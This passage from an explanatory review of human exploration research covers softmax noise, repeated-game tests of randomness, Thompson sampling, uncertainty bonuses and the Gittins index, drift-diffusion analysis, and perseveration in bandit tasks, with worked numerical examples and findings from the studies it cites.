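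Across people, the softmax temperature (which is high when β is low) correlated at 0.71 with how often a person switched machines. Learning noise correlated with switching at −0.14, so people with less precise learning did not switch more. Both kinds of noise were associated with lower accuracy. When the payoffs drifted, the temperature rose and learning noise fell, and the sizes of these two changes were unrelated across people.

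Learning noise therefore seems to be distinct from randomness in choice, and a β from a model without learning noise is likely to reflect both. Lee and colleagues interpret the temperature that remains after accounting for learning noise as exploration. But it may also reflect lapses, which make people switch too and have no separate parameter in their model.

Outside bandit tasks, researchers have tested whether noise arises in the calculation or in the response by varying how much people have to calculate. *Noise in Cognition* describes an experiment in which participants combined several visual cues to judge which answer was correct. Noise in the calculation would build up with every cue, while noise in the response would not depend on the number of cues. Noise in the calculation explained almost all of the participants' departures from ideal performance.

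### Meeting the same choice twice

The last reading in the table is that the person's choices only look random because the model leaves out something they depend on. Siyu Wang and Robert Wilson give the example of someone who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever a former partner is inside. The person's choices will seem unpredictable to a researcher who records only the restaurants. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), they tested how much of the apparent randomness in the horizon task comes from factors missing from the model.

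Wang and Wilson had 80 students play each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them about the repeats. The forced choices and the payoffs were the same both times, so the first free choice was the same decision. They excluded 15 students who did no better than chance at finding the better machine by the end of the long games, though including them did not change the main results. The other 65 played an average of 154 games, which gave about 65 pairs each.

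The inference depends on how often the two choices in a pair differ. Suppose a person picks the machine with the lower average in 20% of games of a certain kind. If something about the payoffs on the screen always causes these mistakes, they will repeat them when the game returns, and the two choices will never differ. If the cause is noise that changes every time, they will make the mistake only on the first occasion with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8, and only on the second with the same probability, so the choices will differ in 32% of pairs. For any error rate p, pure noise would make the choices differ in 2p(1 − p) of pairs.

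Researchers need to apply this formula to one kind of game at a time. Someone who errs purely at random, in 10% of easy games and 50% of hard ones, will make different choices in 18% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones, or 34% overall if the two are equally common. Their average error rate is 30%, for which the formula gives 42%, so a researcher who used the average would conclude that this person was more consistent than chance allows. Wang and Wilson therefore made a separate prediction for each difference in average payoff and for each pattern of forced choices. Simulated choices from a purely random model matched the combined predictions.

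The real participants' choices in repeated games often differed, but less often than pure noise would produce. This was true in both [1 3] and [2 2] games, with one choice left and with six.

To put a number on it, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which the player chooses the right-hand machine whenever the following sum is above zero:

difference in average payoff + information bonus + side preference + repeated noise + fresh noise

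The information bonus favours the machine seen only once. The repeated noise, which has the same value in both games of a pair, accounted for 14% of the noise variance. The fresh noise, which has a new value in each game, accounted for the other 86%, and its standard deviation was two to three times that of the repeated noise.

The repeated noise can include any reaction to the payoffs that the model leaves out. For instance, the model uses the plain average of the payoffs from each machine, but people tend to overweight the latest payoff. Someone who does this will make the same "mistake" whenever the same sequence returns. As a check, Wang and Wilson removed the information bonus from the model. The estimate of the repeated noise went up, as it should, and the estimate of the fresh noise stayed the same.

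They regard 14% as a minimum and 86% as a maximum, because the fresh noise also includes anything predictable that differed between the two occasions. The player might have been looking at a different part of the screen, or the previous game might have made them avoid one side. A strategy that runs across several games would also count as fresh noise. The design can detect only causes within the repeated game.

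The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 28.8%. When Wang and Wilson fitted the model to simulated choices, they recovered the fresh noise almost exactly but underestimated the standard deviation of the repeated noise by about 32%. A rough correction for this would raise the share from 14% to about 26%.

Even if the other 86% were truly random, it would not necessarily be exploration, because lapses and errors in averaging the payoffs would also differ from one occasion to the next. Repeating a choice separates the predictable part of a person's behavior from the unpredictable part, and random exploration is only one source of the unpredictable part.

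Both kinds of noise were larger when six choices remained. The standard deviation of the fresh noise rose by 7.1 points and that of the repeated noise by 2.6, which were proportionally similar increases. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may give less weight to the payoffs when they have more choices left. Everything else that influences them would then become larger relative to the payoffs by the same factor, even if the noise itself had not changed. Wilson's group had earlier analysed response times and found that the signal became weaker relative to the noise in long games, but they could not establish which of the two had changed.

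If players gave less weight to the payoffs, the fitted information bonus, measured in points, would also rise, while a general increase in noise would leave it unchanged. The bonus did rise in the long games, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because players also have good reason to value information more when they have six choices left.

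## Randomness that changes with uncertainty or with the choices left

A single β fitted to all of a person's choices will be low whether the person is careless or explores at random. But random exploration, unlike carelessness, should increase when people have more to learn and when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Researchers have tested both predictions by varying either how uncertain people are about the options or how many choices remain.

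### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, proposed by William Thompson in 1933, is the standard model of randomness that grows with uncertainty. Before each choice, the learner draws one number for each option from a normal distribution that represents their belief about its average payoff, then chooses the option with the highest number. If the learner knows the options well, the numbers fall close to the expected values, and the learner nearly always chooses the better option. The numbers vary widely when the learner knows little, so the choices vary too.

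With two options, A and B, the learner chooses A whenever A's number minus B's is above zero. This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is V = μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B², because the variances of independent draws add. The square root of that variance is the total uncertainty, TU. The probability that the difference is above zero is therefore

P(A) = Φ(V / TU)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

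Softmax multiplies V by a constant, whereas Thompson sampling divides it by TU, which shrinks as the learner gains experience. If A is ahead by 2 points and TU is 2, a learner using Thompson sampling chooses A with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If TU doubles to 4 and V stays the same, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Softmax would need a β of 0.83 to match the first probability and 0.40 to match the second. A single β fitted to both situations would lie between these values and would not show the change in randomness.

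### A model with three weights

Samuel Gershman put value, uncertainty and Thompson sampling into one probit regression, which is like a logistic regression but uses Φ:

P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

RU is the relative uncertainty, σ_A − σ_B. The table shows what several sets of weights predict when A is ahead by 2 points and the learner is equally unsure of both options, so RU is zero.

| w₁, w₂, w₃ | Strategy | P(A) if TU = 2 | P(A) if TU = 4 |
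|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0 | Softmax, nearly | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Value and uncertainty bonus | 84% | 84% |
| 0, 0, 1 | Thompson sampling | 84% | 69% |
| 0.25, 0, 0.5 | Mixture of softmax and Thompson sampling | 84% | 77% |

The first strategy only approximates softmax because Φ has a slightly different shape from the logistic curve. In the second strategy, the uncertainty bonus φ equals w₂/w₁, or 1 point per point of uncertainty. The bonus has no effect in the table, but if B's σ were 2 points larger than A's, it would cancel A's lead and lower the probability of choosing A to 50%.

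Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, use the name Thompson sampling only when the weights are 0, 0 and 1. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, require only that w₂ is zero, so their version can also include ordinary softmax noise. A statement that "Thompson sampling" fits well or badly can therefore refer to either of two models.

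Tomov and colleagues call the full formula the exact form of the simplest hybrid of the two exploration strategies. But *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a hybrid does not follow from giving each option a noisy score. If a learner added an uncertainty bonus to each option's random draw, TU would divide the bonus as well as V. The weights are best understood as a summary of what choices depend on, and people need not carry out the calculation in this form.

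### Gershman's experiments

Gershman published two experiments with this approach in 2018. According to Gershman's data archive, *exploration*, one machine paid variable amounts and the other a fixed amount in the first experiment, while both paid variable amounts in the second. In the second experiment, 44 participants each played 20 rounds of ten choices. The machines' averages came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and individual payoffs varied around them with variance 10. The model with all three weights fitted these choices better than models using value alone, value with an uncertainty bonus, or Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues got the same result from the data when they replaced the Kalman filter with a learning rule based on the circuitry of the basal ganglia.

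Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, estimated the weights separately for each of the 44 participants and found that Thompson sampling alone described many of them well, while others used a mixture. The three-weight model misses some predictable behaviour. Binz and Schulz fitted the same choices with a neural network trained to play such bandits under a limit on its complexity. The network had a Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 5,563, compared with 6,159 for the three-weight model. BIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The network was the best model for 32 of the 44 participants.

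Short rounds like these have two weaknesses as a test. First, uncertainty and the number of choices left both fall during a round, so someone who simply takes more care towards the end will resemble a Thompson sampler. Second, V and V/TU are strongly correlated. Suppose a participant tries B once and then keeps choosing A. For an ideal learner, TU is 4.3 after one payoff from each machine and still 3.2 at the last choice, because the learner still knows little about B. V/TU is therefore roughly proportional to V. If A leads by 3 points throughout, a w₁ of 0.28 alone gives A an 80% chance of being chosen on every trial, while a w₃ of 1 alone gives 76% at first and 82% at the end. In such data, a larger w₁ can easily compensate for a smaller w₃, and researchers have since measured this trade-off in people's fitted weights.

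Gershman's next experiment, published in 2019, varied total and relative uncertainty independently. Each machine was labelled "safe" if it paid the same amount every time, or "risky" if its payoffs varied. The labels did not indicate which machine paid more on average. Gershman and Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, repeated the experiment online with 116 people, who played 30 rounds of ten choices. The machines' average payoffs again had a variance of 100, and the payoffs of a risky machine had a standard deviation of 4.

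When one machine is safe and the other risky, swapping the labels reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves the total unchanged. An uncertainty bonus would make people favour the risky machine, even when the expected values are equal. Replacing two safe machines with two risky ones raises the total uncertainty without making either machine more uncertain than the other. Under Thompson sampling, people's choices would then depend less steeply on the difference in value.

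Gershman and Tzovaras found both effects, as Gershman had before. Swapping the labels shifted preference towards the risky machine but did not significantly change the slope. With two risky machines the slope was shallower than with two safe ones, and preference did not shift significantly. They also compared four versions of the probit model:

| Terms in the model | BIC |
|---|---|
| V | 13,493 |
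| V/TU | 17,262 |
| V and RU | 12,874 |
| V, RU and V/TU | 12,689 |

Adding V/TU to the other two terms improved the fit, but V/TU on its own did far worse than V. The safe machines probably explain this. Gershman and Tzovaras gave safe payoffs a variance of 0.00001 in the model, so after one payoff from each of two safe machines, a 5-point lead makes V/TU about 1,100. A pure Thompson sampler would then never choose the worse machine, but people sometimes do, and w₃ has to be tiny to allow for their mistakes. After five payoffs from each of two risky machines, however, the same lead makes V/TU only 2, and with a tiny w₃ the model predicts choices little better than chance.

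Gershman and Tzovaras acknowledge that poorer learning could also cause the shallower slope with risky machines. Variable payoffs are harder to average, and a person with inaccurate estimates will often choose the wrong machine without intending to explore. Gershman and Tzovaras consider the improvement from adding V/TU important evidence against this explanation. But the model computes V and TU for an ideal learner, and TU is high in the same rounds where people's estimates are likely to be worst. Errors in learning could therefore inflate w₃ too.

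The same study gives some reason to treat overall randomness and randomness that follows uncertainty as separate. People with a COMT gene variant linked to more dopamine in the prefrontal cortex chose more randomly overall. However, total uncertainty did not have a larger effect on their randomness than on other people's. A variant of another gene, which affects the response to dopamine deeper in the brain, was associated with a larger effect of total uncertainty on randomness. The smaller COMT group had only 27 people, so these associations need replication.

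### Relative and total uncertainty in the brain

Tomov and colleagues gave the safe-and-risky task to 31 people in a brain scanner. The fitted weights were 0.166 for V, 0.175 for RU and 0.005 for V/TU, all significantly above zero. If Tomov and colleagues treated safe machines as Gershman and Tzovaras did, even the small weight on V/TU could matter. It would make the choice between two well-known safe machines almost certain when V/TU is 1,100, but would have practically no effect when V/TU is 2. The V/TU term would then mainly distinguish pairs of machines that people know completely from all other pairs, and would barely respond to smaller differences in uncertainty. In this smaller sample, the slope differed between two safe and two risky machines in the expected direction, but not significantly (p = 0.07).

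Tomov and colleagues then looked for brain activity that varied with the two kinds of uncertainty. An earlier study by David Badre and colleagues had pointed to two regions at the front of the right hemisphere. Activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex followed relative but not total uncertainty. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex followed total but not relative uncertainty, although the difference between the two effects there was not significant. When Tomov and colleagues searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of places they had looked, they did not find the rostrolateral effect.

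They also used the activity to estimate how uncertain each person was on each trial, and added these estimates to the choice model. An estimate of total uncertainty from the dorsolateral region lowered the BIC from 6,410 to 6,359, while an estimate of relative uncertainty from the rostrolateral region lowered it only to 6,407. In each region, an estimate of the other kind of uncertainty did not improve the model.

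If the brain literally draws and compares values, the difference between the draws should have a variance of TU². Tomov and colleagues found that activity in the motor cortex reflected the combined terms of the choice model, and that its unexplained variance increased with TU², though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.05). The link between motor activity and the combined terms disappeared when they controlled for response time. They argue that a gradual decision process would produce this result because it links response time closely to the strength of preference.

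Fan, Gershman and Phelps later applied the approach to larger samples in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*. They found effects of relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and value difference in two studies with 985 people altogether.

### More than two options

With two options, a Thompson sampler chooses the one with the higher expected value at least half the time. Uncertainty makes the choice more random without favouring the unfamiliar option, so researchers treat Thompson sampling as purely random exploration. Wang and colleagues note that this does not hold with more than two options.

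Suppose a person expects 60 points from each of two familiar machines, with a σ of 1, and 59 points from an unfamiliar one, with a σ of 8. When the unfamiliar machine is compared with just one familiar machine, its draw is higher 45% of the time. When it is compared with both, its draw is the highest 42% of the time, and each familiar machine's draw is the highest only 29% of the time, so the person chooses the machine with the lowest expected value most often. Adding the second familiar machine mainly reduces how often the first is chosen, because both of their draws are close to 60 and only one can be the higher. The unfamiliar machine's draw is sometimes far above both.

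This pattern also violates Luce's choice axiom, because adding a third machine reverses which of the other two the person chooses more often. In a restless bandit with four machines, a softmax rule could represent such behaviour with a positive φ, even though the person never added a bonus for uncertainty.

### More choices left

The horizon task changes the value of exploring while uncertainty stays the same. In a [2 2] game, total uncertainty (TU) at the first free choice is 8 points whether the player has one choice left or six. Thompson sampling does not depend on the number of choices left, so it predicts equally random choices in both cases.

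Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the task in 2014 with 31 Princeton students, who played 320 games each. They fitted a logistic model to the first free choices. The model included an information bonus, in points, for the machine seen only once and a measure of decision noise, which is inversely proportional to β. Both were larger with six choices left than with one. Of the 30 participants in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus in the long games and 28 had more decision noise. With six choices left, the group chose the less familiar machine half the time when its observed average was 8 points lower. Since σ for the two machines differs by about 3.4 points, this corresponds to a φ of about 2.4. Decision noise also fell during the long games, as expected if people explore less when fewer choices remain.

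An ideal player would have no decision noise in either condition, because a well-chosen information bonus is a better way to explore. Wilson and colleagues suggest that randomness may partly make up for a badly chosen bonus. Choosing randomly is also far easier than calculating the right bonus.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, replicated both effects in pooled data from 1,392 people. To test whether the extra noise in long games might be a pattern too complicated for the logistic model, they trained several kinds of neural network to predict the same choices. If long games contained more hidden structure, the networks should have improved predictions most in those games. Networks given each person's identity predicted an average of about 82% of choices correctly in short games and 76% in long ones. Logistic models fitted to each person predicted 80% and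 74% correctly, so the gap between short and long games was about 6 percentage points with either method. A gap was already present in each person's first game, and information about earlier games did not remove it.

This agrees with the repeated-choice experiment, in which most of the noise differed between identical games. However, the networks could only find patterns in the information they received, which did not include a player's shifting attention. Unpredictability by itself also does not show that the randomness has a purpose, since people may take less care when more choices remain. The networks' accuracy rose during the long games, but at the last choice, when exploring no longer helps, it was still below the level in short games.

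### A weaker signal or a lower threshold

If β falls when more choices remain, some part of the decision process must have changed. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, used response times to investigate which. In their drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one machine or the other. In its simplest form, the evidence drifts towards the better machine at an average speed of kV, where V is the difference in payoff, and the thresholds lie at distances of +a and −a from the starting point. With the variance of the noise set to 1,

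P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2akV))

This is the softmax rule with β = 2ak. Choices alone cannot show whether a lower β comes from a lower threshold, which means deciding on less evidence, or from a lower k, which means the payoffs provide a weaker signal relative to the noise. But the two changes affect response times differently. The average decision time is (a / kV) × tanh(akV), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The table starts from a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5.

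| Change | Probability of choosing the better machine | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.92 |
| k halves | 62% | 0.98 |
| a halves | 62% | 0.24 |

A weaker signal slows decisions slightly, while a lower threshold makes them much faster. Feng and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to data from 46 people in the 2014 experiment and a later experiment. In the long games, k fell to about 65% of its short-game value and the threshold fell to about 93%. They concluded that random exploration mainly reflects a change in the signal-to-noise ratio.

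Multiplying the two percentages gives a β of about 60% of its short-game value. The logistic model gave a larger fall, to between 43% and 46%. In the long games, the payoffs also had less influence on the starting point of the evidence, which may explain some of the difference.

Response times cannot distinguish a weaker signal from stronger noise, because doubling the noise has the same effect as halving both the signal and the threshold. Feng and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could separate the two. A weaker signal would reduce the average neural response to a difference in payoff, while stronger noise would make that response more variable.

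The model does help to interpret the information bonus, however. Feng and colleagues found that information had a larger effect on the drift itself when players had six choices left. Neither a weaker payoff signal nor more noise would produce that increase, so players seem to value information more when they have more choices left. A larger bonus alone would not show this, because the bonus could also rise in long games if players merely gave less weight to the payoffs.

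## What the uncertainty bonus measures

In the horizon task, information about an option is worth points only if players can use it in a later choice, so it makes sense for them to give up more points for it when they have more choices left.

Suppose machine A always gives 60 points. Machine B also gives a fixed number of points, but the player has never tried it and thinks 50 and 66 are equally likely. They expect 58 points from B, so with one choice left they should take A. With two choices left, trying B first gives 2 fewer points on average than taking A, but half the time the player finds that B gives 66 and earns 6 extra points on the last choice. That chance is worth 3 points, so they should try B. With six choices left, it is worth 15.

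### From the Gittins index to a fitted weight

In 1979, John Gittins described a general method for solving bandit problems. The learner calculates a single number for each option, now called its Gittins index, and picks the option with the highest index. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) explains the index with a thought experiment about retirement. A learner has only one option and can either keep choosing it or retire permanently on a fixed salary, paid on every remaining trial. The index is the lowest salary at which the learner should retire at once.

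With two choices left, a player who tries machine B and then takes the better of B and a salary s earns 58 + (66 + s)/2 on average. Retiring at once earns 2s. The two are equal when s is 60.7. The same calculation for other numbers of choices gives:

| Choices left | Break-even salary | Bonus above the expected 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 63.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 65.2 | 7.2 |

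The Gittins index applies to an endless series of choices in which each payoff is worth a fraction γ of the same payoff one trial earlier. B's index is 64.5 if γ is 0.9 and 60.7 if γ is 0.5. Learners with a lower γ, who are less patient, should therefore give up less immediate payoff for information.

This bonus is laborious to calculate in realistic tasks, and the option with the highest index is certain to be the best choice only if the other options do not change while it is being chosen, whereas in a restless bandit they do. Computer scientists therefore often use upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which have a simpler bonus. In the version that Speekenbrink Lab's *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part I)* (2019) describes, the learner adds a fixed multiple of σ to each option's expected value and picks the option with the highest total. If the multiple is 1.96, the total is the upper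 end of a 95% confidence interval, so the learner judges every option by how good it could plausibly be. Psychologists put the same total into a softmax rule and estimate the multiple, called φ, from people's choices.

A fixed multiple of σ is only a rough substitute for the value of information, because it doesn't depend on how many choices remain or how much the learner would learn from one more payoff. Suppose σ is 8 for two machines, but individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 4 for one machine and 16 for the other. In a Kalman filter, a single payoff removes 80% of the variance in the learner's belief about the steadier machine, but only 20% for the noisier one. The steadier machine is the better one to learn from, yet both get the same bonus. Piray proves that, for a given σ, the ideal bonus never rises with payoff noise and never falls with drift, but knows of no experiment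 that has tested whether people explore this way.

A learner can do well without an uncertainty bonus. Speekenbrink Lab simulated 200 choices in a restless bandit with four options. An upper-confidence-bound learner earned 9,489 points when its bonus was the best multiple of σ, about 1.1. A softmax learner with the best inverse temperature and no bonus earned 9,549, and random choice earned 5,169. These totals come from one sequence of payoffs, so the small difference between the two learners is weak evidence that either is better.

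### Reading φ in points

A φ of 1 means that the person will give up one point of expected payoff for each extra point of σ. They are indifferent between a machine with an expected payoff of 60 and a σ of 4 and one with an expected payoff of 56 and a σ of 8. In effect, they value each machine at one σ above its expected payoff, a level that its true average has a 16% chance of exceeding.

Since μ and σ are both in points, φ has no unit and, unlike β and ρ, does not change if a researcher rescales the payoffs. In many analyses of the horizon task, the information bonus is in points instead, and a bonus of 3.4 points corresponds to a φ of 1 for an ideal learner.

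A positive φ can reflect a strategy for earning more later, in which case it should disappear when no later choice can use the information. It can also reflect a taste for information, which might persist to the last choice. A third possibility is that the researcher has misjudged what the person expected at the start. Suppose someone begins every game expecting 60 points from both machines, and gives this expectation the same weight as one observed payoff. In a [1 3] game where every payoff is 50, their estimate is then 55 for the machine seen once and 52.5 for the machine seen three times. They prefer the less familiar machine by 2.5 points because fewer payoffs have corrected their initial optimism about it. A researcher who assumes that they began by expecting 50 would explain the same preference with a φ of 1.5.

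A person with a φ of −1 likes a machine with an expected value of 64 and a σ of 8 only as much as one with an expected value of 60 and a σ of 4. A negative φ can't come from a plan to maximise average earnings, because a learner can ignore information and so never loses by having it. Piray's proof accordingly gives a bonus of zero or more. A person with a negative φ may dislike the unknown or care about something besides average earnings, or the estimate of φ may reflect another habit, such as repeating choices, rather than a dislike of uncertainty.

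Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, argue that people want to learn about the unknown because it may offer new rewards, but also want to avoid it because it may be dangerous. If the prospect of information adds 1.5 points per point of σ to an option's value for a person, and the danger subtracts the same amount, their φ is zero, just as it would be if they didn't care about uncertainty.

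### Preferences that resemble the bonus

An option can look unfamiliar without its payoff being more uncertain. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) separated novelty from uncertainty in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*. Fifteen people chose between four landscape photographs, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1, and from time to time another photograph replaced one of the four. The participants had seen half of the photographs in an earlier session, without learning what they paid. Familiar and unfamiliar photographs were therefore equally uncertain when they first appeared in the choice task, so a bonus based on σ would favour neither.

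People nevertheless preferred the unfamiliar photographs. In a delta-rule model with separate starting values, an unfamiliar photograph started at £0.41 and a familiar one at £0.37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence (p = 0.01). Wittmann and colleagues suggest that people use novelty as a stand-in for uncertainty because the two usually occur together outside the laboratory. Comparing options that are no longer new also helps separate novelty from uncertainty. In their apple-picking task, Dubois and colleagues gave a novelty bonus only to trees with no earlier apples, while an uncertainty bonus would also favour a tree with one earlier apple over a tree with three.

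Some people like variable payoffs even when they know how much the payoffs vary. To detect this, a researcher could show a person 100 payoffs from each of two machines with the same average, one paying a constant amount and the other varying with a standard deviation of 8. The person's σ for the variable machine is then only 0.8, so an uncertainty bonus with φ = 1 adds only 0.8 points to that machine's value. Someone who still strongly prefers the variable machine likes risk. In Gershman's task with safe and risky machines, the risky machine has both the larger σ and the more variable payoffs, so a preference for it could reflect either an uncertainty bonus or a liking for risk.

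Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose a person has one choice left between two machines with the same expected value. They know machine A's average exactly, and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 11.3. Machine B's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8, but the person is also uncertain about its average, with a σ of 8. The next payoff is equally unpredictable from both machines, because 8² + 8² is about 11.3². A person who cares only about risk is therefore indifferent, while an ambiguity-averse person chooses A. If that person switches to B when they have many choices left, they evidently think the information is worth the discomfort.

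A person might keep track only of how often they have tried each option. In a restless bandit, σ grows again when they leave an option alone, but the count stays the same. Suppose they have chosen machine A 20 times, but not in the last 20 trials, and machine B five times, all in the last five trials. In Daw and colleagues' experiment, σ would be about 11 for A and 4 for B. A positive φ would therefore favour A, while a bonus for rarely chosen options would favour B.

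The horizon task is less useful for this purpose. Witte and colleagues measured information by how many times a player had seen each machine. But the difference in counts is the same in every [1 3] game, so a bonus based on an ideal learner's σ would fit the first free choices equally well.

### How the learning model changes φ

The fitted φ depends on the learning model that supplies σ. In *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, Guo and Yu (2021) fitted three learning models to the same choices and found a much larger bonus with one than with the other two.

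The choices came from an experiment in which 21 people played 128 games with three machines each. Participants knew that each machine's average payoff stayed the same throughout a game. Every game began with six forced choices. In half of the games, the player saw four payoffs from one machine, two from another and none from the third, and in the other half they saw two from each. The player then made between one and six free choices, without knowing how many there would be.

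Guo and Yu compared a delta rule with a bonus based on sample counts, a Kalman filter for average payoffs that stay fixed, and a Kalman filter for average payoffs that change and drift towards a centre. All three fitted better with an uncertainty bonus. The filter for changing averages fitted best, even though the averages stayed fixed, and it fitted better than the delta rule for 20 of the 21 people. One reason is that σ falls steeply after the first payoff from a new machine, while a count changes by the same amount every time. The count-based bonus failed to capture how people often tried the unseen machine once and then returned to a machine they knew.

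In the best-fitting model, φ averaged 4.05, with a standard error of 0.53. Since σ was often between 10 and 20 points, the bonus was often worth 40 to 80 points, as much as a typical payoff or more. In this model, uncertainty accounted for over half of the first free choices. Guo and Yu conclude that a poor learning model can make directed exploration look weaker, and choices more random, than they are.

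The estimate of 4.05, however, partly compensates for the low values that the model assigns to neglected machines, so it should not be read as the reward these people would knowingly give up for information. The same model had an average drift centre of −82 points, although no machine in the task ever gave less than 1 point. With the average estimates, the expected value of a machine that the player has not yet seen falls from 40 points to about 2 during the six forced choices. If σ is then 18, the bonus adds 73 points, but about half of this only cancels the fall.

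The sign of φ also needs careful interpretation, because people with a negative value can still choose the unseen machine more often than chance. Two of the 21 people had negative values, −0.99 and −1.18. They chose the unseen machine in 50% and 44% of their first free choices, compared with an average of 68% for the others and the 33% expected from random choice.

In a restless bandit, the drift that the model assumes can also change the estimate of φ. If a person chose one option on the last trial and another on the trial before, the options' σ values differ by about 0.8 points when the assumed drift has its true standard deviation of 2.8, and by about 20 points when it has the value of 51 that Daw and colleagues estimated. A one-point preference for the option chosen less recently would then correspond to a φ of 1.2 with the true drift and 0.05 with the estimated one. Wittmann and colleagues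 note that Daw and colleagues' experiment found no sign of an uncertainty bonus, and suggest that its machines lacked the novelty that attracts people. The assumed drift may also have contributed to that result.

Uncertainty can also affect choices without an uncertainty bonus. In *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) gave people 200 choices between four options whose average payoffs drifted from trial to trial. They compared several models and found evidence that a substantial number of participants considered how likely each option was to be the best, as in Thompson sampling.

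Thompson sampling differs from an uncertainty bonus when the less familiar option is expected to be better. Suppose machine B's expected reward is 5 points higher than machine A's, and the uncertainty σ is 5 for both. If B's σ rises to 12, a Thompson sampler chooses B less often (65% of the time instead of 76%), while someone with a positive uncertainty bonus φ chooses it more often.

### Separating the bonus from choice noise

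If the uncertainty bonus and choice noise reflect different processes, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Zajkowski and colleagues tried this by magnetically stimulating the right frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to exploration. They used 40 seconds of rapid pulses, which can make the tissue under the coil less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Each person played the horizon task after stimulation of this region and, at least five days earlier or later, after control stimulation of the top of the head. Of 31 volunteers, 25 provided complete data.

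Frontopolar stimulation made people choose the less familiar machine less often in [1 3] games with six choices left, but not in [1 3] games with one choice left. It had no significant effect on how often they chose the machine with the lower average in [2 2] games. In the fitted model, the information bonus in the long games fell by about 4.8 points, equivalent to a fall in φ of about 1.4 for an ideal learner. Decision noise did not change noticeably.

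The effect on strategic exploration is less certain than the 4.8-point change makes it seem. The increase in the bonus from short to long games shrank by about 3.1 points, and the probability that it shrank at all was 94%. The bonus also trades off against the person's starting expectations, as in the example of the optimistic player, though Zajkowski and colleagues found that this trade-off could not explain the fall in the long games. The stimulation may also have reached neighbouring regions. A study of 25 people could easily miss a modest effect on noise.

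Directed and random exploration can be separate processes and still vary together. In another sample of 277 people, Zajkowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the two. They suggest that a general drive to explore might influence both.

Another way to separate directed from random exploration is to measure patience, because a person who cares little about future rewards has less reason to give up immediate reward for information. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 82 students the horizon task and a questionnaire with 27 choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. They estimated each student's discount rate k from the answers, assuming that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD) now.

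Students with higher discount rates showed a smaller increase in choices of the less familiar machine from short to long games (r = −0.30, p = 0.007). The discount rate was unrelated to the increase in random choice (r = 0.04). The theory predicts the smaller increase because impatient people should avoid the less familiar machine in long games, where information is useful. But the discount rate was unrelated to choices of that machine in long games (r = −0.01). The smaller increase came from the short games, in which impatient students chose the less familiar machine more often (r = 0.35).

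Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also like risk, which would attract them to the less familiar machine in both kinds of game. In long games, their lower interest in future rewards might cancel this attraction. The researchers did not measure attitudes to risk, so this is a guess. It is also unclear why discounting over days should matter within a game. At the students' average k of 0.03, a reward loses about 0.002% of its value over a minute. If patience affects exploration here, it must do so as a broader trait, not through the discounting formula.

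Even the direction of this result depends on how a researcher measures the bonus. Averaged over short and long games, choices of the less familiar machine would correlate *positively* with the discount rate, at about 0.2 judging by the published figures. A researcher who fitted a single φ to both kinds of game could therefore conclude that impatient people explore more.

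## What the perseveration parameter measures

The perseveration parameter ρ measures how much people repeat their last choice beyond what expected value and uncertainty explain. Many people return to the option they have just chosen more often than its payoffs justify, whereas an uncertainty bonus draws them towards options they have neglected. The option chosen last is usually also the most familiar, so a positive ρ can resemble a dislike of uncertainty.

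Exploitation also produces repetition. Someone who expects far more from machine A than from machine B will nearly always choose A, so a high rate of repetition is not evidence of perseveration. The two can be distinguished after poor payoffs, when exploitation can favor switching while perseveration still favors repeating the last choice. Suppose a person with a β of 0.29 expects 60 points from each machine and is equally unsure of both. They choose A and receive only 50. With a learning rate of 0.3, their estimate for A falls to 57, and if only expected payoff mattered, they would choose A again 30% of the time. With a ρ of 4.11 points, they do so 58% of the time. If A pays 50 again, the estimate falls to 54.9 and the probability of a third choice of A falls to 43%, so perseveration of this size delays switching by about a trial.

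Perseveration can last a long time. In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, some participants kept choosing an avatar that hardly ever reacted positively to them.

With two options, a negative ρ indicates a tendency to alternate. If ρ is −4.11 and the machines are otherwise equal, the person above repeats a choice 23% of the time. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, suggest that novelty seeking could cause this alternation. The effect of ρ doesn't depend on the last choice's reward, unlike a habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss.

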